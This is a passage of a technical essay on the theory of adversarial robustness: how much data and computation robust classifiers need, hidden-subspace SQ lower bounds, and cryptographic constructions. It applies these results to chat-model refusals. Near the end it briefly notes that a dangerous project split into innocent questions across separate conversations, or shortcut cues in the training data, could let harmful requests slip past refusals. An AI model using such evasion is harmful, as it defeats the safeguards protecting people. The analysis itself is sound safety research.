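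Without an attacker, one labelled example is enough. The learner treats it as an estimate of the pattern, multiplies each number in a new input by the matching number in the example, and adds up the products. If the total is positive, it assigns the input to the example's class, and if negative, to the other class. Suppose n is 10,000 and σ is 5, so that the noise in each number is much larger than the pattern. The total averages 10,000 for inputs from the example's class and −10,000 for the others, and noise typically shifts it by about 2,500. The learner therefore misclassifies about one input in 20,000.

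An attacker can lower the total by moving each number in the input against the sign of its partner in the example. The total then drops by r times the sum of the absolute values of the example's numbers. That sum is about 41,000 because the numbers are mostly noise. With r = 0.5, a tenth of the noise already present, the total drops by about 20,000 and nearly every input gets the wrong label. On random inputs the errors in the estimate mostly cancel, but the attacker makes them all lower the total. With a classifier built from the true pattern, the total would drop by only about 5,000, and the classifier would make practically no mistakes.

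Averaging several examples gives a cleaner estimate. In this case, averaging 4 examples leaves a robust error of about 70%, while averaging 10 reduces it to about half a percent. The number of examples needed grows like r²σ², which is proportional to r²√n. Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging works with that many examples, up to a constant, when r is at most ¼. They also proved that no learning method can do much better, even with unlimited computing. With fewer than a constant times r²√n/log n examples, any method's robust error is close to 50%.

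The proof of this lower limit starts by using the training examples to estimate where new inputs will probably lie, which is around some best guess g for the first class and around −g for the second, with the same spread. When examples are few, every number in g is smaller than r. The attacker can then subtract g from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second, which makes the two classes look identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier, so the same perturbation works against every model trained on those examples.

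How much extra data robustness needs depends on the details of the data. In a second task from the same paper, every number is −1 or +1 and agrees with the hidden pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. Rules that only add up weighted numbers need many more to be robust, but a rule that first rounds each number to −1 or +1 erases any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust too. Handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed. On CIFAR-10 the step made no significant difference. On more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

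A related gap appears in simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind chat models. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in the prompt. After adversarial training on many Gaussian-mixture tasks, such a model can approach the best possible robustness on a new task of the same kind without further training, even though the examples in the prompt are unperturbed. It still needs more examples for robust predictions than for ordinary ones.

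### Learning under any distribution

One task cannot settle whether robustness needs more data in general. Theorists usually fix a class of possible rules and ask how many examples suffice for any distribution of inputs. The answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that refuse a request when its harm score exceeds a cutoff have VC dimension 1. They can label any single request either way, but given two requests with different scores, no cutoff refuses the lower-scoring one and accepts the other. Rules that divide n-dimensional space with a flat cut through the origin have VC dimension n.

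If a class has VC dimension v and contains a perfect rule, ordinary learning needs about v/η examples to reach an error rate of η, up to a constant and a small added term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. If no rule in the class is perfect, about v/η² examples are enough to get within η of the best rule's error rate.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked how these numbers change when there is an attacker. Each input could have any set of altered versions, which the learner knew, and an error was counted if any version received a label other than the original input's correct label. They first showed that for some classes of VC dimension 1, a learner that must choose a rule from the class can fail however many examples it gets, even though the class contains a perfectly robust rule.

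Their construction uses 3m inputs, all with the correct label "yes". Each rule answers "yes" everywhere except at m weak spots, which are altered versions of m different inputs. No two rules share a weak spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. Only 2m of the inputs occur, and one rule has all its weak spots next to the m inputs that don't. A learner that has seen m examples can't tell which of the other inputs occur, so whichever rule it picks will probably have weak spots next to inputs that occur. Combining such classes for every m produces a class for which no fixed amount of data is enough.

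A rule that always answered "yes" would be perfect, but it isn't in the class. A majority vote among any three of the rules gives the same answers, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that some vote of this general kind works for every class of finite VC dimension. In this setting, a learner can therefore always come close to the most robust rule in the class, provided that it may choose a rule outside the class.

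A learner can still stay inside the class in some cases. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves this for flat cuts and the usual distance limits. But the bound on the number of examples for the general 2019 method could grow exponentially with v, and it was unknown at the time whether that growth was necessary or came from a weakness in the proof.

### Voting removes the extra cost

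The apparent need for more data was a weakness of the proof. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) showed that about v/η examples suffice when the class contains a perfectly robust rule. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same result, and also showed that about v/η² examples suffice when no rule is perfect, as in ordinary learning. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can do nothing, so no general method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

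Both methods use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner draws many random subsets of the training examples, finds a rule with the lowest robust error on each subset, and takes a majority vote among the rules. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a subset with probability one half. The exact version of their method uses all 2^m subsets of the m examples.

Their proof for the perfect-rule case leaves out one example at a time and classifies it using the vote trained on the others. For q of the left-out examples, the vote gets some altered version wrong, and the proof picks one such version for each. Half of all subsets omit a given one of these q examples, and at least half of those subsets produce a rule that gets its chosen version wrong. So for each of the q versions, at least a quarter of all subsets produce a rule that gets it wrong. Therefore, at least one subset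 in 16 produces a rule that gets q/5 or more of the versions wrong.

A class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (2.7q/v)^v different patterns of right and wrong answers on q inputs, which is far fewer than 2^q when q is large. Many subsets must therefore share a single pattern with at least q/5 errors. But a subset's rule handles every altered version of every example in that subset, so a subset can produce this pattern only if it omits every example marked wrong in it. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit all of those examples. If q were much larger than v, this fraction would be smaller than the fraction of subsets that share the pattern, which is a contradiction, and the arithmetic gives q ≤ 60v.

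With a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote fails on at most 600 left-out examples, so its robust error on new inputs averages at most about 1%. The argument does not depend on the geometry of the attack, because it requires only one bad version of each example.

### Why the two results agree

The 2026 theorems concern the worst-case distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues study a particular one. In the worst case, learning a flat cut in n dimensions takes a number of examples proportional to n, with or without an attacker. In their two-class task, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √n. The two clouds bring both well below the worst case, but they reduce the number of examples less for robust learning than for ordinary learning.

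Worst-case guarantees are also of little use for predicting how much data real networks need. These networks have such large VC dimensions that, even for ordinary learning, the theorems would require more examples than anyone has. Yet networks do well at ordinary learning with the data available. Equal guarantees for robust and ordinary learning therefore don't imply that both need the same amount of data in practice.

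More data also can't bring a classifier's error under attack below the lowest that any classifier can achieve. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies data in which the probability of each label varies smoothly from input to input. It splits the difference between a classifier's error under attack and the lowest possible error without an attack into two parts. One part shrinks with more examples at the same rate as in ordinary learning. The other depends on the attacker's radius and the shape of the decision boundary, and in the worst case it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

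The definition of an attack matters even more. The 2026 theorems compare the decision with the original label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, instead required the decision to be correct at the altered point. They proved that learning linear boundaries on Gaussian data can then take exponentially many examples, even when the attacker's change is small relative to the length of the input vector. Because of concentration of measure, an attacker can move most inputs into the error region unless that region is extremely small, and shrinking it that far takes an enormous sample. If the attacker can flip k bits of an n-bit string, the exponent grows like k²/n, according to *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022). This bound therefore forces the sample to grow exponentially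 with n when k is a tenth of n, but not when k is around √n.

For faint noise added to a picture, the two definitions agree. Robust learning would then need an exponential amount of data only if harmful and harmless inputs were both concentrated and well separated, which is hard to reconcile with the geometry in the previous section.

### The cost moves to computing

Each step of bagging calls a procedure that finds a rule with the lowest robust error on a set of examples. The theorems assume this procedure is available. In practice, adversarial training only approximates it, and a fast exact version may not exist for a given class of rules.

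Montasser's method can also need many calls. The number is about equal to the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of rules and inputs. It is the size of the largest set of rules that inputs can split into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For flat cuts, the dual VC dimension is about the same as the VC dimension, and for some simple neural networks it is at most a fixed power of the VC dimension. In the worst case it is 2^(v+1) − 1, or about two million when v is 20. This is still far fewer calls than the 2019 method could need, since that number could grow like m^v, and the calls in Montasser's method can run in parallel.

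Montasser proved that some classes require this many calls. A learner that makes fewer calls than the dual VC dimension can have a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time, regardless of how much data it has. Ordinary learning needs only three calls to the corresponding procedure. The proof uses two inputs that have opposite correct labels but get the same label from each rule returned so far, so no combination of those rules can distinguish them. Extra examples don't help because the construction always leaves most such pairs unseen.

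### What is left of the "not enough data" explanation

As Schmidt and colleagues showed, a dataset large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robustness. But the extra data needed in their task is modest, since √n is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. When attacks leave the correct label unchanged, the 2026 theorems also rule out the stronger claim that robustness inherently needs more data than ordinary learning across all distributions. This strengthens the case Bubeck and colleagues made against world 3.

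The CIFAR-10 result is also weaker evidence of a data shortage than it first appeared. A network that is robust on its training examples and fragile on new ones may have trained on too few, but the 2019 construction produces the same gap with any amount of data because the learner has to commit to a single rule. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks by a method like theirs, and leave open whether this would narrow the gap in practice.

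The theorems also assume that the learner knows every alteration an attacker may make, which is doubtful for refusals. The alterations are easy to specify when they are faint noise on an image, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to rephrase a harmful request. A developer may therefore need more data to discover what the attacks look like, and the theorems don't address that need. When the alterations are known, world 3 looks unlikely, and the harder question is whether any fast algorithm can find the robust rule that the data determine.

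## A task that is easy to learn and intractable to learn robustly

In world 4, the data determine a fast robust classifier, but no fast algorithm can find it. Bubeck and colleagues constructed such a task in May 2018 and knew of no earlier work linking adversarial examples to limits on computation. An ordinary learner solves their task perfectly with a linear classifier. With unlimited time, a learner could also solve it robustly from a modest number of examples, but most standard learning algorithms belong to a class that would need exponentially many steps.

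### Few examples, unlimited time

Suppose a learner has a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust. The learner attacks each candidate on the training examples and keeps the one that fails on the fewest.

Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, one of which never fails. Then 70,000 examples of each class are almost certainly enough to rule out every candidate that fails on more than 1% of either class. Such a candidate passes t examples of that class with probability at most 0.99^t, so the probability that any of them passes every test is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 30,000. Doubling the number of candidates requires only about 70 more examples of each class.

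Bubeck and colleagues proved the general version. If one of N candidates has robust error at most δ in each class, then a number of examples proportional to

(δ + δ′) / δ′² · log N

is enough to find, with probability at least 2/3, a candidate with robust error at most δ + δ′. The argument is the same, except that the best candidate may now fail sometimes, so the learner compares failure rates instead of demanding a perfect score.

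They extended this to infinite families by covering each family with a finite list of near-copies, which slightly reduces the radius. For example, if each class resembles the output of an image-generating neural network, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers. They based their case against world 3 on this result.

The bound covers only the number of examples, not the computing time. Testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one takes about 10³⁰¹ tests, each of which involves a search for the worst perturbation. A better method might avoid most of this work, as ordinary learning usually does. Placing a task in world 4 requires a proof that no such method exists.

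### Learning from averages

Nobody knows how to prove this for every possible algorithm, so researchers either assume that another problem is hard or restrict the algorithms they consider. Bubeck and colleagues took the second approach, using the statistical query (SQ) model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced.

A statistical query (SQ) learner gets averages over the data instead of individual examples. It submits a function that gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and it receives the average of that function over each class, with an error of up to τ. Each query can depend on earlier answers, and after its last query the learner must output a classifier. With real data, one could answer T queries by averaging over roughly T/τ² examples.

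Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, fits this description well. Each step computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly. That is one average per weight, so a step for a network with a million weights amounts to a million queries. Adversarial training fits too, because the worst perturbation of an example depends only on that example and the current network. Other SQ methods include logistic regression and support vector machines, two older ways to fit a classifier.

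*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that the SQ model describes gradient descent only under some conditions. A gradient averaged over 100 examples still contains information about each one if it is recorded to enough digits. When gradients are precise enough for the number of examples averaged, gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that uses individual examples. With coarse enough gradients and large enough batches, it can do no more than an SQ learner. An SQ lower bound is therefore good evidence about ordinary training, which isn't designed to exploit the last digits of its gradients, but it isn't a proof about every use of gradient descent.

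### Two classes with the same averages

The task needs two classes that look alike to anyone who computes averages and different to anyone who knows where to look. The smallest case uses a single number x. In the first class, x is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, x is 0 with probability 2/3, and −1.732 or 1.732 (the square root of 3) with probability 1/6 each. The average of the k-th power of x is called its k-th moment. The odd moments are all zero, and the even ones are:

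| Average of | Bell curve | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x⁶ | 15 | 1 | 9 |

The first class matches the bell curve in its first three moments, and the second matches it in its first five. Averages of x, x² and x³ therefore can't distinguish the classes. But points from different classes are always at least 0.73 apart, so a single x is enough to identify its class.

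The average fourth power still differs between the classes when x is hidden, but the difference is much harder to detect. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, and x is its position along one secret direction. The input follows a bell curve along every direction at right angles to that one. If a learner picks a direction at random, it will be nearly at right angles to the secret one, with a cosine of about 0.01 between them. If the cosine is c, the average fourth power along the learner's direction is 3 − 2c⁴ for the first class and 3 for the second. The difference is then about 0.00000002, and detecting it above the random variation would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ examples.

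*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that does better than random guessing. When the examples' positions along the secret direction are −1 and 1, it finds the direction from somewhat more than n² examples in n dimensions. Here n² is 100 million, which is large but not exponential in n. The smallest case is tractable, but it shows how the direction is hidden.

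To make it intractable, Bubeck and colleagues used more points. For any m, Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a classical method of numerical integration, gives m weighted points that match the first 2m − 1 moments of the bell curve. Bubeck and colleagues assigned m points to one class and m + 1 to the other. The two sets interleave, with gaps that shrink only like 1/√m. With 10 and 11 points, the classes have the same first 19 moments but differ in the twentieth. Detecting that difference by averaging twentieth powers along a random direction would take about 10⁹⁰ examples.

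The final version has two more changes. First, each point becomes a narrow bell curve with standard deviation 1/m, because the proof requires classes with smooth densities. The moments still match. Second, there are k secret directions at right angles to each other instead of one, and each class follows its own pattern along all of them. The gaps combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so two inputs that differ by at least 0.73 along each of 25 directions are at least 3.65 apart. A classifier that uses all k directions, which together span the hidden subspace, can therefore withstand much larger perturbations than one that uses a single direction.

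### The coordinate that gives the label away

So far the task is hard to learn even without an attacker. The last step makes ordinary learning trivial by adding a number to each input. This number is 0 for the first class and ρ for the second, where ρ can be arbitrarily small. A classifier that checks whether the number exceeds ρ/2 is always right, and standard methods such as logistic regression can learn such a threshold quickly.

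The same classifier fails under attack because the attacker only has to move one number by slightly more than ρ/2. More data would not help. The classifier already makes no errors on ordinary inputs, so minimizing average error on them would not lead the learner to a different one.

Learning the task robustly is as hard as learning the original task, which lacks the extra number that reveals the class. Suppose a learner found a classifier that withstood every change of length ρ. Take an input from the original task and attach a 0 to it. If the input belongs to the first class, 0 is the right number, so the classifier labels it correctly. If it belongs to the second class, the result is exactly ρ away from the same input with the right number attached, so the classifier must still label it correctly. The classifier would therefore solve the original task.

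A rotation makes the setting look more like an image. It spreads the revealing coordinate over the whole input, adding ρ to each number or subtracting ρ from it. The numbers typically have size √n, so the clue becomes a very faint pattern across the entire input. The theorem still holds, now with a limit on the largest change to any single number.

### What the theorem guarantees

For all small enough ρ and γ, and for inputs of n numbers, Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a family of such tasks with these properties:

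- almost every input has length at most a constant times √n;
- some classifier is robust at a radius proportional to √(1/γ), and a number of examples proportional to n determines one with a robust error of 1%;
- a linear classifier is perfect without an attacker, and a learner can find it in polynomial time;
- at any radius above ρ, an SQ learner needs at least 2^(n^a) queries to reach a robust error of 1%, for some constant a > 0, even when the answers are accurate to exponentially many parts.

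The last condition is generous to the learner. Answering queries that precisely from real data would itself take exponentially many examples.

The number of matching moments, m, is about n^γ. The number of hidden directions, k, has to stay below roughly m log n/log m, because each extra direction makes the classes easier to detect. This limits the radius, which is proportional to √(k/m), to about √(log n/log m), or √(1/γ). Accepting a somewhat weaker limit on precision allows a radius close to √(log n). For a 224 by 224 colour image, √(log n) is about 3.5, while a typical input has length 388. The theorem therefore concerns tasks on which robustness to faint perturbations is possible, and it leaves open whether a larger gap between classes would make robust learning easy.

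This radius would be impossible on Gaussian data, where a balanced classifier always has many inputs near its boundary. The inputs here lie in thin layers with almost nothing between them, so the boundary can run through the gaps. The concentration theorems therefore don't apply to this data, even though its low moments don't distinguish it from Gaussian data.

Bubeck and colleagues' proof starts with an exponentially large family of subspaces that are almost at right angles to each other. For any one query, only a tiny fraction of these subspaces would produce an answer noticeably different from the answer for pure Gaussian noise. So someone could answer every query as if both classes were noise, and each answer would rule out only that tiny fraction. Until the learner has asked exponentially many queries, most subspaces remain possible, and the answers give no evidence for one over another.

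This bound can be weak at realistic input sizes. With the angles chosen in the proof, the number of subspaces is at most about 2^(n^0.02), ignoring constants. For an image with 150,528 numbers, n^0.02 is about 1.3, so the literal bound is only two or three queries. Choosing other angles in the same proof would give a much larger exponent, but the theorem provides no useful figure for any particular input size.

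### Algorithms that look at single examples

Some algorithms fall outside the SQ model, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues expected this classifier to fail too, because the distances from an input to examples of either class have nearly the same distribution. They believed the task was hard for every algorithm but couldn't prove it. The only fast solutions they knew for exponentially SQ-hard problems involved linear equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. They wrote that a fast algorithm for their task would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

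In 2021, two groups independently found fast algorithms for a closely related task. Zadik and colleagues showed how to find a single secret direction from n + 1 examples when each example's position along it is exactly −1 or 1. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gave a similar method for a wider range of positions.

The method is easiest to follow when the positions are whole numbers. Given any n + 1 examples in n dimensions, the learner can compute multipliers, not all zero, that make the examples add up to zero. The same multipliers must make the unknown positions along the secret direction add up to zero, because each position is a weighted sum of the numbers in its example, using the same weights for every example. So the learner needs small whole numbers that solve one equation with known, untidy coefficients. A 1982 algorithm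 called LLL, after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, finds them quickly. It works on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The learner can then use ordinary linear algebra to find the direction from the positions.

One equation is enough only because it holds exactly. There are 2^(n+1) ways to assign −1 and 1 to the examples, and by chance the best wrong assignment misses zero by only about 2^(−n). If noise shifts the positions by more than that, the right assignment can no longer be told apart from the wrong ones. Diakonikolas and Kane used 2n examples, which give n equations, and could tolerate noise exponentially small in n. When the positions are k arbitrary values instead of whole numbers, as with Gauss–Hermite points, the noise must be even smaller, about 2^(−nk²) up to a constant in the exponent.

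The noise in the 2018 task is far above this limit. With ten points, its standard deviation is 0.1, while in 10,000 dimensions the lattice method tolerates at most about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Zadik and colleagues therefore call their algorithm brittle and note that it doesn't bypass the known SQ bounds, which assumed layers with some thickness.

Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, proved the SQ bound from matching moments alone, without requiring any thickness. An exact version with enough matching moments is therefore hard for every SQ algorithm, even though LLL solves it easily. Similarly, Gaussian elimination quickly learns a parity function from clean data but fails once a few labels are wrong. So SQ hardness is weak evidence about problems with exact hidden structure, and much stronger evidence about problems with noisy data,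 such as photographs and sentences.

*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) lists lower bounds on the hidden-direction problem for three other families of algorithms: low-degree polynomial tests, polynomial threshold functions and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger optimization problems. The sum-of-squares bound, from *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024), means that if the first 19 moments match, the method needs nearly n¹⁰ examples in n dimensions, or about 10⁴⁰ in 10,000 dimensions. But LLL also beats low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares on exact points, so these bounds, like those in the SQ model, don't rule out every efficient algorithm.

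### Evidence from cryptography

An argument that covers every algorithm has to assume that some other problem is hard. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gives such an argument for a close relative of the 2018 task. Learning with errors, or LWE, is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, and many encryption schemes depend on its difficulty. In one form of the continuous version, the data look Gaussian except along a secret direction, where they form evenly spaced layers. The learner has to distinguish such data from pure Gaussian noise.

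A fast algorithm for this problem would provably yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximately solving the hardest cases of standard lattice problems, and no one has found such a quantum algorithm despite long effort. The proof allows layers whose thickness shrinks only polynomially with n, so it covers the noisy case that LLL can't handle. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later connected the problem directly to ordinary LWE.

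Bruna and colleagues presented their result as an answer to the open question of whether the 2018 task is hard outside the SQ model. Their task is close to the 2018 one, but its layers are evenly spaced instead of sitting at Gauss–Hermite points. Their proof also requires layers no more than about 1/(2√n) apart, which is much finer than the 2018 spacing when γ is small. Such fine layers would allow robustness only at a tiny radius if there were one secret direction, but with many, the distance between clusters can grow to about 1 and the proof still works.

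The hardness of lattice problems became less certain in November 2026, when an internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in time n^(O(log n)), far faster than expected. The hidden-direction result relies on unstructured lattices, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reported in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack on those, quantum or classical. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The case that noisy hidden directions are hard to find is therefore at least as strong as before. Other researchers have since built robust-learning tasks directly from cryptography.

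### What would play these parts in a refusal

Revealing coordinates for refusals are easy to imagine. One candidate is the blunt opening that made OpenAI's o3 refuse the pyrotechnics question. If such openings nearly always come with harmful requests in the training data, a model can score well by reacting to them. Similarly, if a developer collects most harmful pictures from one website whose software leaves a faint compression pattern, the model could learn the pattern instead of the content. An attacker could then erase the pattern without visibly changing the picture.

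A hidden subspace is harder to find. If the first 19 moments match, every product of up to 19 features has the same average in both classes. For refusals, this would roughly mean that no word or combination of up to 19 words was more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones. Requests for bomb-making instructions don't meet this condition. A dangerous project split into many innocent questions, asked in separate conversations, comes closer. So does a request written in a strong cipher, but a model that can't read the cipher can't give a useful answer either.

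In the 2018 task, a learner that fails to find the hidden subspace has learned nothing about it, whereas a chat model that gives a working answer to a harmful request already represents much of what the request asks for. Deciding whether to answer is a separate matter, and an optimized image might disrupt that decision while leaving the representation intact. Still, much of the information a robust refusal needs is already in the model, so training doesn't have to discover it from scratch.

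The theorem also assumes the learner has only labelled data from the two classes. The task would be easy if someone described the hidden subspace to the learner, which takes 250,000 numbers for 25 directions in 10,000 dimensions. Developers of chat models provide a lot of outside help of this sort, including written policies and a vast amount of text that explains why some things are dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover whether that help is enough, so this has to be tested empirically.

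People's robustness counts against worlds 1 and 2, but it is weak evidence about how hard it is to find a good classifier from examples, because a person who knew the hidden subspace would also classify inputs quickly and robustly.

Experiments on photographs are more informative. In the 2018 task, a fast SQ learner can't do even slightly better than chance once the radius exceeds ρ. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 47% of new CIFAR-10 photographs under attack, whereas always giving the same answer would be right on 10%. So ordinary photographs contain some robust patterns that gradient descent can find. A milder version of world 4 remains possible, in which part of the distinction between classes is easy to learn robustly and the rest is hidden.

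Bubeck and colleagues' most important open question was whether a similar result holds for natural distributions, and they noted that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is. A developer could at least look for signs that a similar result holds for refusals by removing the suspected cues from the training data and training the model again. They could, for instance, rewrite harmful and harmless requests in the same style or recompress every image in the same way. In the 2018 task, a fast SQ learner would fall to chance without the revealing coordinate. If the retrained model still learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, its training data must contain other usable signals, although an attacker might be able to remove those too.

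## Tasks built from cryptography

The lower bound on the hidden-subspace task covers only algorithms that work from averages. In November 2018 Bubeck and colleagues constructed a second task that no fast algorithm can learn robustly, provided an assumption from cryptography holds. The following year Degwekar and colleagues found a flaw in the second task, showed how to fix it, and constructed several more tasks.

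### One-way functions, generators and trapdoors

Multiplying large primes appears to be a one-way function, easy to compute and hard to invert. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from truly random bits. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function.

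A trapdoor is a secret that makes the hard direction easy. For example, someone who knows one of the primes can recover the other by division. Generators with trapdoors require a stronger assumption than one-way functions. Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues (2016), in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, showed that these generators are equivalent to a form of public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can read it. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from one-way functions alone.

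### Telling generated strings from random ones

Bubeck and colleagues started with a task for world 2, in which robust classifiers exist but every one is too slow to run. Suppose a generator turns 5,000-bit seeds into 10,000-bit strings. One class is the generator's outputs and the other is random strings. By the definition of a generator, no fast algorithm can tell the classes apart, even without an attacker.

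With unlimited time, however, a classifier can robustly tell outputs from random strings because outputs are so rare. It labels a string "generated" whenever the string is within 500 bit flips of some output, so it is right about every output even after an attacker flips 500 bits. An attacker can get a random string misclassified only if the string is within 1,000 flips of an output, which is true of at most about one string in 10⁹³.

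World 4 requires a fast robust classifier that exists but that no fast learner can find. For this, Bubeck and colleagues used a generator that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986. With toy numbers, it works as follows:

1. Multiply two secret primes, here 7 and 19, to get N = 133.
2. Start from a square, here 4, and square repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 133. This gives 16, 123, 100 and 25.
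3. For every number except the last, output 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. Then output the last number in full. The result is 0, 1, 0, followed by 25.

Someone who knows the primes can run this backwards. In this arithmetic, 25 has four square roots (5, 33, 100 and 128), but only 100 is a square. 100 is even, which matches the last 0. Repeating the step gives 123 and then 16, and their parities match too. A random string would almost never pass this test, because its last number would be a square only about a quarter of the time, and after that each bit would match with probability one half.

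Nobody knows how to take the first step back without the primes. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that when N is the product of two large unknown primes, no fast algorithm can tell squares from certain non-squares that resemble them. If this is true, no fast algorithm can tell the generated strings from random ones. Extra examples don't help, because anyone who knows N can make as many as they like by squaring. A learner with unlimited time could factor N, so robust learning needs only a number of examples proportional to the length of N in bits.

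As in the hidden-subspace task, the last step adds a bit that reveals the label, 0 for generated strings and 1 for random ones. An ordinary learner can classify every string correctly by reading this bit. If an attacker always sets the bit to 0, a classifier can stay accurate only by distinguishing generated strings from random ones without it. Under the assumption, every fast learner then does little better than a coin flip.

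### The flaw in the fast classifier

The test with the primes works only on an intact string, but a robust classifier has to cope with changed bits. If an attacker has flipped one bit of a 10,000-bit string, someone with the primes can undo each possible flip in turn, which takes 10,000 tests. Two flips take about 50 million tests, and ten take about 3 × 10³³. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that this classifier runs in polynomial time only if the number of flipped bits stays constant as the input grows. The slow classifier tolerates flips in a constant fraction of the bits.

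Bubeck and colleagues claimed that one classifier was both fast and maximally robust, and repeated the claim in their 2019 conference paper. It may still be true, but nobody has proved it. The obstacle is that if an attacker garbles the last number, there is nothing to take the square root of.

Cryptographers had met almost the same problem for a different reason. The Micali–Schnorr generator, a close relative, is part of an international standard that recommends particular values of N. Evidence suggests that the US National Security Agency wrote this part of the standard and chose the prime factors of N, so people wondered whether it could use them to predict the generator's output. In *On the Possibility of a Backdoor in the Micali-Schnorr Generator* (2023), Davis, Green and colleagues could neither find such an attack nor rule one out. But they proved that a generator of the same design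 stays secure if its arithmetic is replaced with an ideal scrambling step that anyone can reverse. So being able to reverse each step isn't enough to break the design, and an attack would have to exploit the arithmetic itself.

### Repairing the task with an error-correcting code

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some bits change. A simple code repeats every bit five times, but an attacker can defeat it by flipping three copies of one bit. Better codes spread each part of the message over the whole string. Degwekar and colleagues used one that lengthens the message by a constant factor and allows recovery after changes to any eighth of the bits.

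Encoding the generator's output in this way would repair the 2018 task, but they also wanted a weaker assumption than a trapdoor. They used a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key k and an input x and returns a bit F(x). To anyone without the key, the bits look like coin flips, however many they have already seen. Any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom function. The task has four steps:

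1. Choose a secret key.
2. For each example, draw a random string x. Attach F(x) to it for the first class, and the opposite bit for the second.
3. Encode the result, which gives a string of m bits.
4. Put a bit that reveals the label in front.

A classifier with the key ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F(x) and compares it with the attached bit. It is fast and gives the right answer even after changes to any m/8 bits. Degwekar and colleagues sketch a version that tolerates changes to almost half of the bits.

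The attacker only has to set the first bit to 0. The learner must then predict F(x) for strings it has never seen, and no fast learner can do this better than chance. But each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so about 300 examples would almost certainly identify a 256-bit key if someone could test all 2²⁵⁶ keys. The task is therefore in world 4, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

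Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, describe the general recipe as taking any unlearnable problem, encoding it, and appending the label. This makes the result easy to prove but less informative about images. The attack is almost incidental, because nobody could learn the task without the appended label. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the hardness comes from the pseudorandom function, not the perturbations.

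### When the right classifier is too slow to run

The task moves to world 2 if we replace F with a function g that no fast algorithm can compute better than by guessing, with or without a key. Such functions certainly exist. There are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ functions from n bits to one bit, and far fewer small programs, so nearly all of these functions are hard in this sense.

The rest of the construction stays the same. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the string and compute g(x), so it can withstand changes to an eighth of the bits. A fast classifier can only guess once the attacker has erased the label. In world 4, someone who knew the key could give a developer a working classifier. Nobody could do that here, because the classifier itself would be too slow.

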